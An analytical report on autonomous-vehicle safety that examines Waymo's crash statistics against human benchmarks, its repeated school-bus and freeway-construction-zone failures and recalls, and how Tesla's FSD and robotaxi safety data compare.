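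The table below compares the successive snapshots. Most of the crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published figures. For example, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82.12 per cent, which works out to about 1,024 crashes for human drivers and 183 for Waymo. The 44-million-mile row covers only Phoenix and San Francisco, and comes from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

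| Driverless miles | Up to | Injury crashes: Waymo / expected | Airbag crashes: Waymo / expected | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Oct 2023 | 4 / 20 (80% fewer) | – | – |
| 44 million | Dec 2024 | – | 13 / 78 (83% fewer) | – |
| 170.7 million | Dec 2025 | 122 / 666 (82% fewer) | 48 / 278 (83% fewer) | 3 / 38 (92% fewer) |
| 220.6 million | Mar 2026 | 156 / 863 (82% fewer) | 66 / 371 (82% fewer) | 3 / 50 (94% fewer) |
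| 271.3 million | Jun 2026 | 183 / 1,024 (82% fewer) | 80 / 437 (82% fewer) | 3 / 58 (95% fewer) |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed, but the first row is a poor baseline for judging a trend. It records four crashes where 20 were expected, which is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 49 to 95 per cent. Waymo (2023) first announced the reduction as 85 per cent, and with so few crashes, one more or one fewer changes the figure by five percentage points.

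The method also changed between the first row and the later ones. If the 29 per cent increase in the benchmark had applied in 2023, the same four crashes would have represented an 84 per cent reduction. In October 2024 Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity, and one extra crash under that definition would have brought the reduction back down to 81 per cent. In June 2025 the federal reporting rules also changed, making minor scrapes less likely to need a report, but Waymo doesn't expect this to affect its counts of injury and airbag crashes.

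Teoh and colleagues offer the clearest sign of improvement, because they used one method throughout and broke the results down by year. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed, from 4.09 to 4.02. Waymo's rate of injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20. The reportable crash rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a shift in driving between the two cities doesn't fully explain the overall fall.

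The 2023 figures are based on only 16 crashes, about six of which injured somebody. The fall in reportable crashes could easily be due to chance. The fall in injury crashes is harder to attribute to chance, although it excludes seven crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. Waymo had one reportable crash in 2021 and none in 2022, so there is little earlier data for comparison.

The insurance studies also found improvement in property damage claims, which were 76 per cent below the human rate over the first 3.8 million miles and 88 per cent below it over 25 million. Bodily injury claims rose from zero to 92 per cent below the human rate, but a record of no claims over only 3.8 million miles was unlikely to last.

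Over a longer period, the record looks steadier. An earlier IIHS study found that Google's self-driving cars crashed 64 per cent less often than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Teoh and colleagues consider their own figure of 68 per cent consistent with both. They conclude that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it develops its technology and expands its service.

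### The first half of 2026 on its own

Cumulative averages are slow to show recent changes because they include every earlier mile. Subtracting the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals leaves the newest 100.6 million miles, more than a third of all the driverless miles Waymo has reported.

| | Up to Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.61 |
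| Injury benchmark | 3.90 | 3.56 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 83% |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Airbag benchmark | 1.63 | 1.58 |
| Reduction in airbag crashes | 83% | 80% |

Waymo's injury rate fell by 15 per cent, but the human-driver benchmark also fell, by 9 per cent, so Waymo's improvement relative to human drivers was much smaller. The rate of airbag crashes rose slightly.

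Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance. Relative to the benchmark, the injury figures are compatible with anything from a 32 per cent improvement to a 26 per cent deterioration, and the airbag crash figures with anything from a 26 per cent improvement to an 82 per cent deterioration. A moderate improvement or decline in those six months could therefore have gone undetected.

Subtracting the December total from the June total counts all of Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta as driven in the half-year, because only the June total includes Atlanta. Some of those miles date from before 2026. Without Atlanta, the injury rate for the half-year is 0.59 and the reduction is 82 per cent.

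The other flaw is that Waymo seems to have revised its benchmark between March and June. In Phoenix, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers stayed at about 9.5, even though Waymo's cars drove another 11.6 million miles there. If Waymo also lowered the benchmark for older miles, the subtraction understates the human rate for the new miles. Using the June benchmark of 3.77 for the whole half-year would give a reduction of about 84 per cent.

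The same subtraction works for each city.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, up to Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Reduction, up to Dec 2025 | Reduction, Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 71% | 73% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 90% | 91% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 64% | 67% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 80% | 88% |

Waymo improved in all four cities by both measures, although Austin's new figure is based on only four crashes. The overall figure understates this improvement because Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, accounts for a growing share of its driving. Waymo had 54 injury crashes in these four cities in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly 61 it would have had if each city had kept its earlier reduction. The difference is consistent with learning, but chance alone could easily produce it.

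Breaking the results down by software version would test learning more directly, since developers release their fixes in new versions. Waymo pools all its software and hardware releases because, it says, dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. That was a good reason when the record contained four injury crashes. The record now contains 183, enough for a rough but informative comparison of major generations, and Waymo itself says it will be possible to study shorter periods as mileage grows.

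### Serious injuries

Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers rose from 92 per cent in December 2025 to 94 per cent in March and 95 per cent in June. The implied number of crashes was three each time, and the percentage rose because Waymo's cars drove further, which raised the number of such crashes expected of human drivers from 38 to 58.

At the rate up to December, Waymo's cars would have had 1.8 more serious crashes on average over the next 100.6 million miles, with about a 17 per cent chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, a clean record over that distance rules out only rates above about 0.03 per million miles, 1.7 times the earlier rate. The cars could therefore have become much safer, or up to 70 per cent more likely to be in a serious crash.

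Missing police reports may make Waymo's latest months look safer than they were. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it has to request those reports from the authorities. If a report hasn't arrived by the time of publication, Waymo marks the crash's status as "unknown". Reports are most likely to be missing for the most recent crashes.

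After 170.7 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That estimate comes almost entirely from the human crash rate used as the benchmark, because human drivers covering Waymo's 4 million miles a week would have about one such crash every eight days, and Waymo had had only three in total. The estimate is good evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do, but it would have been much the same if the cars had never improved.

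Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

### Why the rate might be flat

The relative rate may have stayed flat because Waymo has learned little from its driverless service. The early progress may have come from simulation and years of testing with a safety driver, which would have exposed the common faults before the service carried paying passengers. The rarer faults would then be appearing too slowly to affect the total. This explanation fits the snapshots but fits less well with the fall in injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024.

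Another possibility is that the cars have improved but have also taken on harder driving. The benchmark adjusts for streets where human drivers crash more, but not for anything that makes a new district difficult only for a driverless car, such as an unfamiliar road layout. The results by city support this explanation a little, since the shift towards Los Angeles hid a small improvement. But the benchmark fell from January to June, so there is no sign that Waymo had moved to streets where human drivers crash more.

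The types of crash that remain suggest a third explanation, that other drivers' mistakes cause many of these crashes. The next table shows the main types of injury crash up to June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 23 | 55 | 59% |
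| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Vehicles collide side to side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the other driver hits the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample, Waymo's car was hit 13 times and hit another vehicle twice. Jang found a similar imbalance across all driverless-car companies, whose cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

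That ratio helps to explain the 48 per cent reduction. A driver who never ran into the car in front, but was hit from behind as often as anybody else, would have about 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than average, which is close to Waymo's figure. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the rear-end and secondary ones, its overall reduction would rise only from 82 to 89 per cent. Better software can therefore improve the overall figure only slightly.

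Waymo may have some control over these crashes, because a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind. Jang looked for signs of this and didn't find any. Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars, although their data are also compatible with no difference.

If other drivers' mistakes keep the crash rate from falling below a certain level, the crashes that Waymo can do more about should still be falling, and in the injury data they are. Injury crashes other than rear-end and secondary crashes fell from 0.32 per million miles up to December 2025 to 0.18 in the first half of 2026. Rear-end and secondary crashes together went from 0.40 to 0.43 over the same periods.

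This is the best evidence in the record that Waymo's cars are still improving, but it is weak. The new figure for the other crashes is based on only 18 crashes, and this is just one of many ways to divide the data. Part of the fall reflects the lower benchmark, and the rest could be chance. Airbag crashes, by contrast, rose from 0.09 to 0.11 per million miles when rear-end and secondary crashes are excluded.

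The pattern across crash types also appeared early. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, broke down the crash record by type at 56.7 million miles. According to Jang, intersection crashes already showed the largest reduction. The cars therefore had what is now their greatest strength before they had driven nearly four-fifths of their miles.

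A better measure of learning would be how many crashes per mile Waymo's own driving causes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of its 64 reportable crashes, and possibly in another five. Ten crashes in 50 million miles are too few to show a trend, but the fleet now drives that far in about three months. If outside researchers judged each new crash the same way, a few years of results could show whether the cars were causing fewer crashes per mile. This measure would still miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

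## When a rare driving failure was found, did the repair hold?

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. They hit no children, so the problem did not appear in the crash counts. But the Austin school district, two federal agencies and Waymo kept dated records that together cover the problem from the first known incident to a year after the repair.

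### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It waited at first, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. A local television station aired a video of the incident (Wessling, 2025). On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

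Waymo's engineers had also noticed that the cars were passing buses more often, and they found the cause that month. Waymo explained it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the way. The update had introduced the fault, much as Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairs can.

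Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district now had 19 on record. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo refused the district's demand to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school.

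Those five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because installation took until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the repair might still have worked.

Early in December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that another two or three violations followed the test. A parking lot is a good place to record how different buses' lights look to a car's sensors, but it is poorly suited to reproducing a busy road where other drivers are ignoring the bus.

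Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. The recall formally recorded an update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, so it made no further changes to the cars. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said its recent fixes were sufficient and again declined to suspend service. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts at least two failed repair attempts. If the recall is one of them, the count includes the November update twice.

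### What happened on 12 January

The best evidence about a later violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It reconstructs the incident from video. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out stopped on a five-lane road in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars drove past the bus on its own side of the road.

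The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

The November update was meant to stop a car from determining on its own that it was in the bus's way. On 12 January the car stopped, stayed where it was and sent a request for help. Until then it had behaved more safely than the human drivers around it, but the remote assistant, who was there as a safeguard, overrode it with the wrong answer. This was a recurrence, because Waymo had told the district that the problem was fixed, and a child in the road faces the same danger whether the car or the assistant makes the mistake. An engineer could still reasonably say that the repair held that morning and that a second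 fault appeared.

The NTSB has not published a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant answered as they did. The account also lists a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

Federal investigators are also looking into a 23 January collision in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. This seems to have been a different kind of failure. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked car and that, according to Waymo, its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her.

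### How often the failure came back

Of the 19 violations the district had listed by 20 November, 14 came before Waymo's assurance and five after it. Five more had occurred by mid-January. The table's rough estimate from these figures assumes that the first 14 all happened after the faulty software became widespread in mid-September, and makes an approximate allowance for school holidays.

| Period | Violations in Austin | School weeks | Violations per week |
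|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September to 5 November 2025 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 to 20 November 2025 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 21 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The weekly count halved after the repair. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a drop at least this large about one time in eight. The improvement per mile may be greater than the table shows, because Waymo's national mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and the first half of 2026, and its mileage in Austin may have grown too.

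Nobody outside Waymo knows how many times its cars encountered a stopped school bus, which is the right measure of exposure. Waymo could probably estimate this number from its driving logs, and publishing it for the months before and after the update would make it much easier to tell whether the repair worked.

A comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Cameras on the district's buses catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so perhaps 3,500 in the half-year when Waymo's cars made 24. Waymo's cars would have matched the average driver if they were about one in 150 of the vehicles that met those buses. One taxi fleet was probably a smaller share of the traffic than that, which would mean its cars did worse than average. Waymo has maintained that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do.

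Those cameras also matter to the learning loop, because in a city without them a Waymo car could pass the same kind of bus and leave no record outside the company. The district had fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024, before Waymo's fault existed.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The Austin figures alone can't explain that majority, since at most ten of the 24 violations happened after 5 November 2025. NHTSA is probably counting later incidents, or ones only Waymo had recorded. The agency is keeping its totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted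 Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, and citations are a fair guide to violations, the problem has become much rarer. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the start of the query. By the 3/n rule, no violations in that time would put the rate below about one every seven weeks, compared with two a week in autumn 2025.

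Citations are an imperfect measure of violations, though. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the original fault, fewer than the violations the Austin district alone recorded. Waymo's wording also suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after the update. Most likely, the first repair failed to stop the violations and later changes greatly reduced them, but NHTSA hasn't yet ruled on either point.

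### The freeway construction zones

Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight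 against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the cars.

The published accounts include no further incidents that summer. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones.

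The recall documents date this last incident to 9 November, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles described three Waymos entering a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. These may be separate incidents. If they are the same one and the department's date is right, the cars entered the closure before the update, so the incident doesn't show that the update failed. The June repair had failed by either account.

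The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. It was also concerned that a Waymo had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the 18 May incidents. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work, whereas in June Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to the freeway.

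Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. By 30 November it still had no final repair, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

In these incidents, cars entered closed lanes or construction zones 24 times from April to November, but 15 of those entries happened on just three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so a summer with few incidents is weaker evidence than the miles driven would suggest. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different closures the cars encountered, which Waymo hasn't published.

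### Repairs that seem to have held

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall of June 2026 as Waymo's sixth. Three earlier recalls, all before the school-bus recall, concerned collisions with objects. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software had misjudged its path. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a utility pole in an alley. The third recall, in May 2025, followed a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains.

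| Failure | What Waymo changed | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a truck under tow, 2023 | Software | No later recall for it |
| Hit a utility pole, 2024 | Software and maps | No later recall for it |
| Hit gates and chains, up to 2024 | Software | No later recall for it |
| Passed stopped school buses, from September 2025 | Software | Yes, by January 2026 at the latest |
| Entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix, April 2026 | Handling of planned closures | Yes, in the Bay Area in May |
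| Drove into a flooded road, April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive | No final repair when Waymo filed the recall in May |
| Entered freeway construction zones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Software, maps of planned closures and remote assistance | Yes, by early November |
| Collided after losing sight of an officer directing traffic, 2026 | Software | Too soon to judge |
| Entered closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | An update, then a halt to freeway driving | No final repair by 30 November |

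The absence of a second recall doesn't prove that the first three repairs worked, since a single repeat of a failure might not have led to a recall. But hitting a pole dents the car, so Waymo would probably notice a recurrence. The crash record is also consistent with the repairs having worked, since Waymo's largest advantage over human drivers is in single-vehicle crashes.

The faults that came back were harder to define. A car should never hit a pole, so engineers can write one test that applies to poles in general. In Waymo's descriptions of the school-bus and construction-zone faults, the car had competing aims and prioritized the wrong one. Sometimes a car should move out of a bus's way, or swerve into the next lane to avoid debris. A repair has to change the car's priorities in the dangerous cases without breaking correct behavior in the others, and there are far more combinations of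 circumstances to test.

Several of the changes kept the cars away from a hazard instead of improving how they handled it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which it described as an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such limits can reduce risk quickly, and Waymo had learned something from deployment about where its cars should not go. But the limits depend on somebody predicting where the water will be, and the risk returns if Waymo lifts them before the cars have improved.

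The most recent repair concerns officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo was in a collision after it followed an officer's directions and something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

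In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that the repeated failures cast doubt on how Waymo checks that its repairs work before relying on them. Koopman asks why anyone should expect the next quick fix to succeed, and whether other fixes have failed without causing a recall or a news story. Koopman also wonders whether a switch to end-to-end learning has made faults harder to remove.

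In response, Waymo points to its overall safety record. A spokesperson described the November recalls as standard steps in a rigorous approach and said the data confirm that Waymo is making roads safer. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was proud of its record but that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

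Both can be right, because these failures barely affect the crash record. Austin and Atlanta schools had publicly reported about 30 illegal passes of school buses, and vehicles had entered closed lanes in construction zones 24 times. No one has reported an injury from any of these incidents. Even if each had carried a 1 per cent chance of an injury crash, they would have been expected to add only about half a crash to the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record up to June 2026. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so that comparison was not designed to cover the construction zones.

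Waymo's low crash rate is therefore a weak response to Koopman's criticism. The rate shows that the cars handle ordinary traffic well, but Koopman questions whether Waymo can remove a rare fault once it has found one. The failed repairs are equally weak evidence that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do. They do support Koopman's point about validation, at least for the two faults that returned, because in both cases the cars failed again in the same situation.

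How far this extends to Waymo's other repairs is unclear. Recalls cover the faults serious or visible enough to need one, and Waymo presumably fixes many more in its routine software releases. Koopman suspects that some of those fixes failed unnoticed, but a great many may have worked. Waymo also has not published anything that would show whether end-to-end learning is to blame.

Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If those cars drive as the current ones do, a repair that prevents 80 per cent of the incidents caused by a rare failure will leave about as many incidents as there were before the repair and the expansion.

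## Do the companies with more driving data have the safer cars?

If driving data were the main thing that made cars safer, the companies with the most data should have the safest cars. Tesla has by far the most. Its customers had driven 12 billion miles using its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), by July 2026, according to Tesla's head of AI, whose claim is reported in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. That is about 44 times the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had counted by the end of June.

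During those 12 billion miles, a person sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over when the software went wrong. The blogger Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. Waymo has more than 100 times as much driverless experience. Comparing the two companies therefore tests whether Tesla's huge supervised record can replace Waymo's much smaller driverless one.

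Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, and later raised the figure to 10 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla has passed both figures but still tells its customers to supervise the car.

### How Tesla learns from its customers' cars

Most of a car's camera footage is uneventful, so Tesla needs ways to pick out the useful clips. A patent summarised in Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data* describes a second "trigger" network that helps select sensor data for training when the car's main neural network can't confidently classify a situation. Engineers who have noticed a weakness, such as unprotected left turns on rainy nights, can also program the fleet to collect more examples.

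Tesla also runs its software in shadow mode, where it predicts how to steer and brake while a person drives, without controlling the car. The computer records where the predictions differ from what the driver does. This can expose mistakes the software makes confidently, which a trigger based on uncertainty would miss. But sometimes the driver is wrong, and the recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choice. Shadow mode is also weak support for the deploy-to-learn claim, because it can collect this data before anybody relies on the software to drive.

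People then review the clips. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer at Tesla. Hundreds of labellers in Utah marked examples of good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. A group in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Some clips showed drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise somebody in a crosswalk.

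The later steps of the learning loop seem to have worked less well. Former staff said that managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts, and treated speeding as a low priority. Five said that teams had worked specifically on school buses. A campaign group's Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024 had shown FSD-equipped Teslas failing to stop for school buses, yet Reuters found that the software was still struggling with them in recent months. Tesla knew about this fault and had an enormous amount of driving data, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why the fault persisted.

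With each update, some behaviours improved and others got worse. Screens in the Utah office showed the average distance between driver interventions, which one former employee said "would go up and down like the stock market". Reuters did not see the videos, and the labellers who gave these accounts saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them. Those clips mainly showed failures, so the labellers' impressions are poor evidence of how often FSD fails.

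### Tesla's own crash figures

The best evidence that FSD has improved comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data supporting its application for approval in Europe. The table shows the rate per million miles of crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint in North America, from January to October of each year. The manual columns cover people driving Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking.

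| Type of road | FSD, 2024 | FSD, 2025 | Manual, 2024 | Manual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Arterial road | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector road | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Local street | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

On urban collector roads, which carry traffic within towns, the FSD rate fell by 43 per cent, far more than chance would readily explain. The apparent rise on highways could easily be chance. Across all roads except highways, FSD had 77 of these crashes in 134 million miles in 2024 and 240 in 706 million miles in 2025, so the rate fell by 41 per cent. The rate for manual driving barely changed. In 2024, Teslas using FSD crashed about as often on local streets as manually driven Teslas, and a year later they crashed 40 per cent less often.

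This is a larger and statistically stronger improvement than any in Waymo's recent record, though Tesla started from a worse position. But it doesn't show that the software learned from customers' driving how to avoid crashes. FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold between the two years, so the 2025 figures include many new users and probably different roads. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't adjust the data for traffic, weather or time of day. Drivers may also have become better at supervising the software.

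The improvement may not have lasted. In federal reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Motorhead counted 414 non-highway crashes in which airbags deployed from January to September 2026, 186 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier. City mileage would have had to grow about 2.9-fold to keep the crash rate level, but Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, but it also finds a decline in Tesla's own safety reports.

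### "Ten times safer"

Tesla's executives have made much larger claims than these figures support. In 2025, its finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. Counting only airbag crashes in both groups reduced the advantage to about three times. That figure was still too high, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars have better safety equipment.

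Tesla replies that the towing data were the closest match among the federal sources it considered, and that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD. The second point is reasonable. In that comparison, cars with FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer airbag crashes in 2025, depending on the type of road, a substantial reduction but well below 90 per cent.

The figures may also miss some serious crashes. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the software was on within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Two US senators also wrote to NHTSA that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). A study of tail risk most needs to include crashes that violent. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismissed Tesla's November 2025 safety report as "marketing puffery".

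### The robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars to intervene. By mid-January 2026 the cars had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one every 57,000 miles. Tesla began taking the employees out of the cars on 22 January. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September, or about one every 83,000 miles.

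The crash rate therefore seems to have fallen after the monitors left, although the difference could be chance. Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also growing quickly. City officials counted about 50 robotaxis in Austin in the spring, and by October NHTSA estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 in all. Without monthly mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether crashes rose in August because the cars drove worse or because they drove more.

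Most of these crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour. In one crash that federal records list as involving hospitalisation, a car hit a pothole in Dallas and a passenger later reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Other drivers caused some of the others. In one month of mid-2026, both reported incidents were people driving into a stopped or parked Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026).

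Human drivers seldom report scrapes like these, so the claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people is unreliable. The IIHS found that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of driverless crashes to the police. If roughly the same share applies to Tesla, its robotaxis had about five such crashes in 2 million miles, or 2.6 per million miles, compared with 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in Waymo's areas. The share is probably higher now, because federal rules have since stopped requiring companies to report many minor scrapes. And with only five crashes, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be lower than Waymo's or higher than the human rate.

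Remote human operators caused some of the crashes. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported the first two after Tesla stopped redacting its descriptions of them, and Motorhead now counts five. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over. Remote staff are there to help when the software can't handle a situation, but they also make mistakes, as when Waymo's remote assistant misidentified the school bus signals in Austin.

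### Which faults went away

One fault in Tesla's older driver-assistance software seems to have almost disappeared. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 into cars that slowed down unexpectedly, after about 300 reports. Tesla had released software updates early that year to address the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, when the agency closed the inquiry, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Owners may have stopped complaining, but a fall this large probably reflects a real repair. The fault was an easy case for learning from use because it was common, drivers noticed it at once, and it seldom put anyone in much danger.

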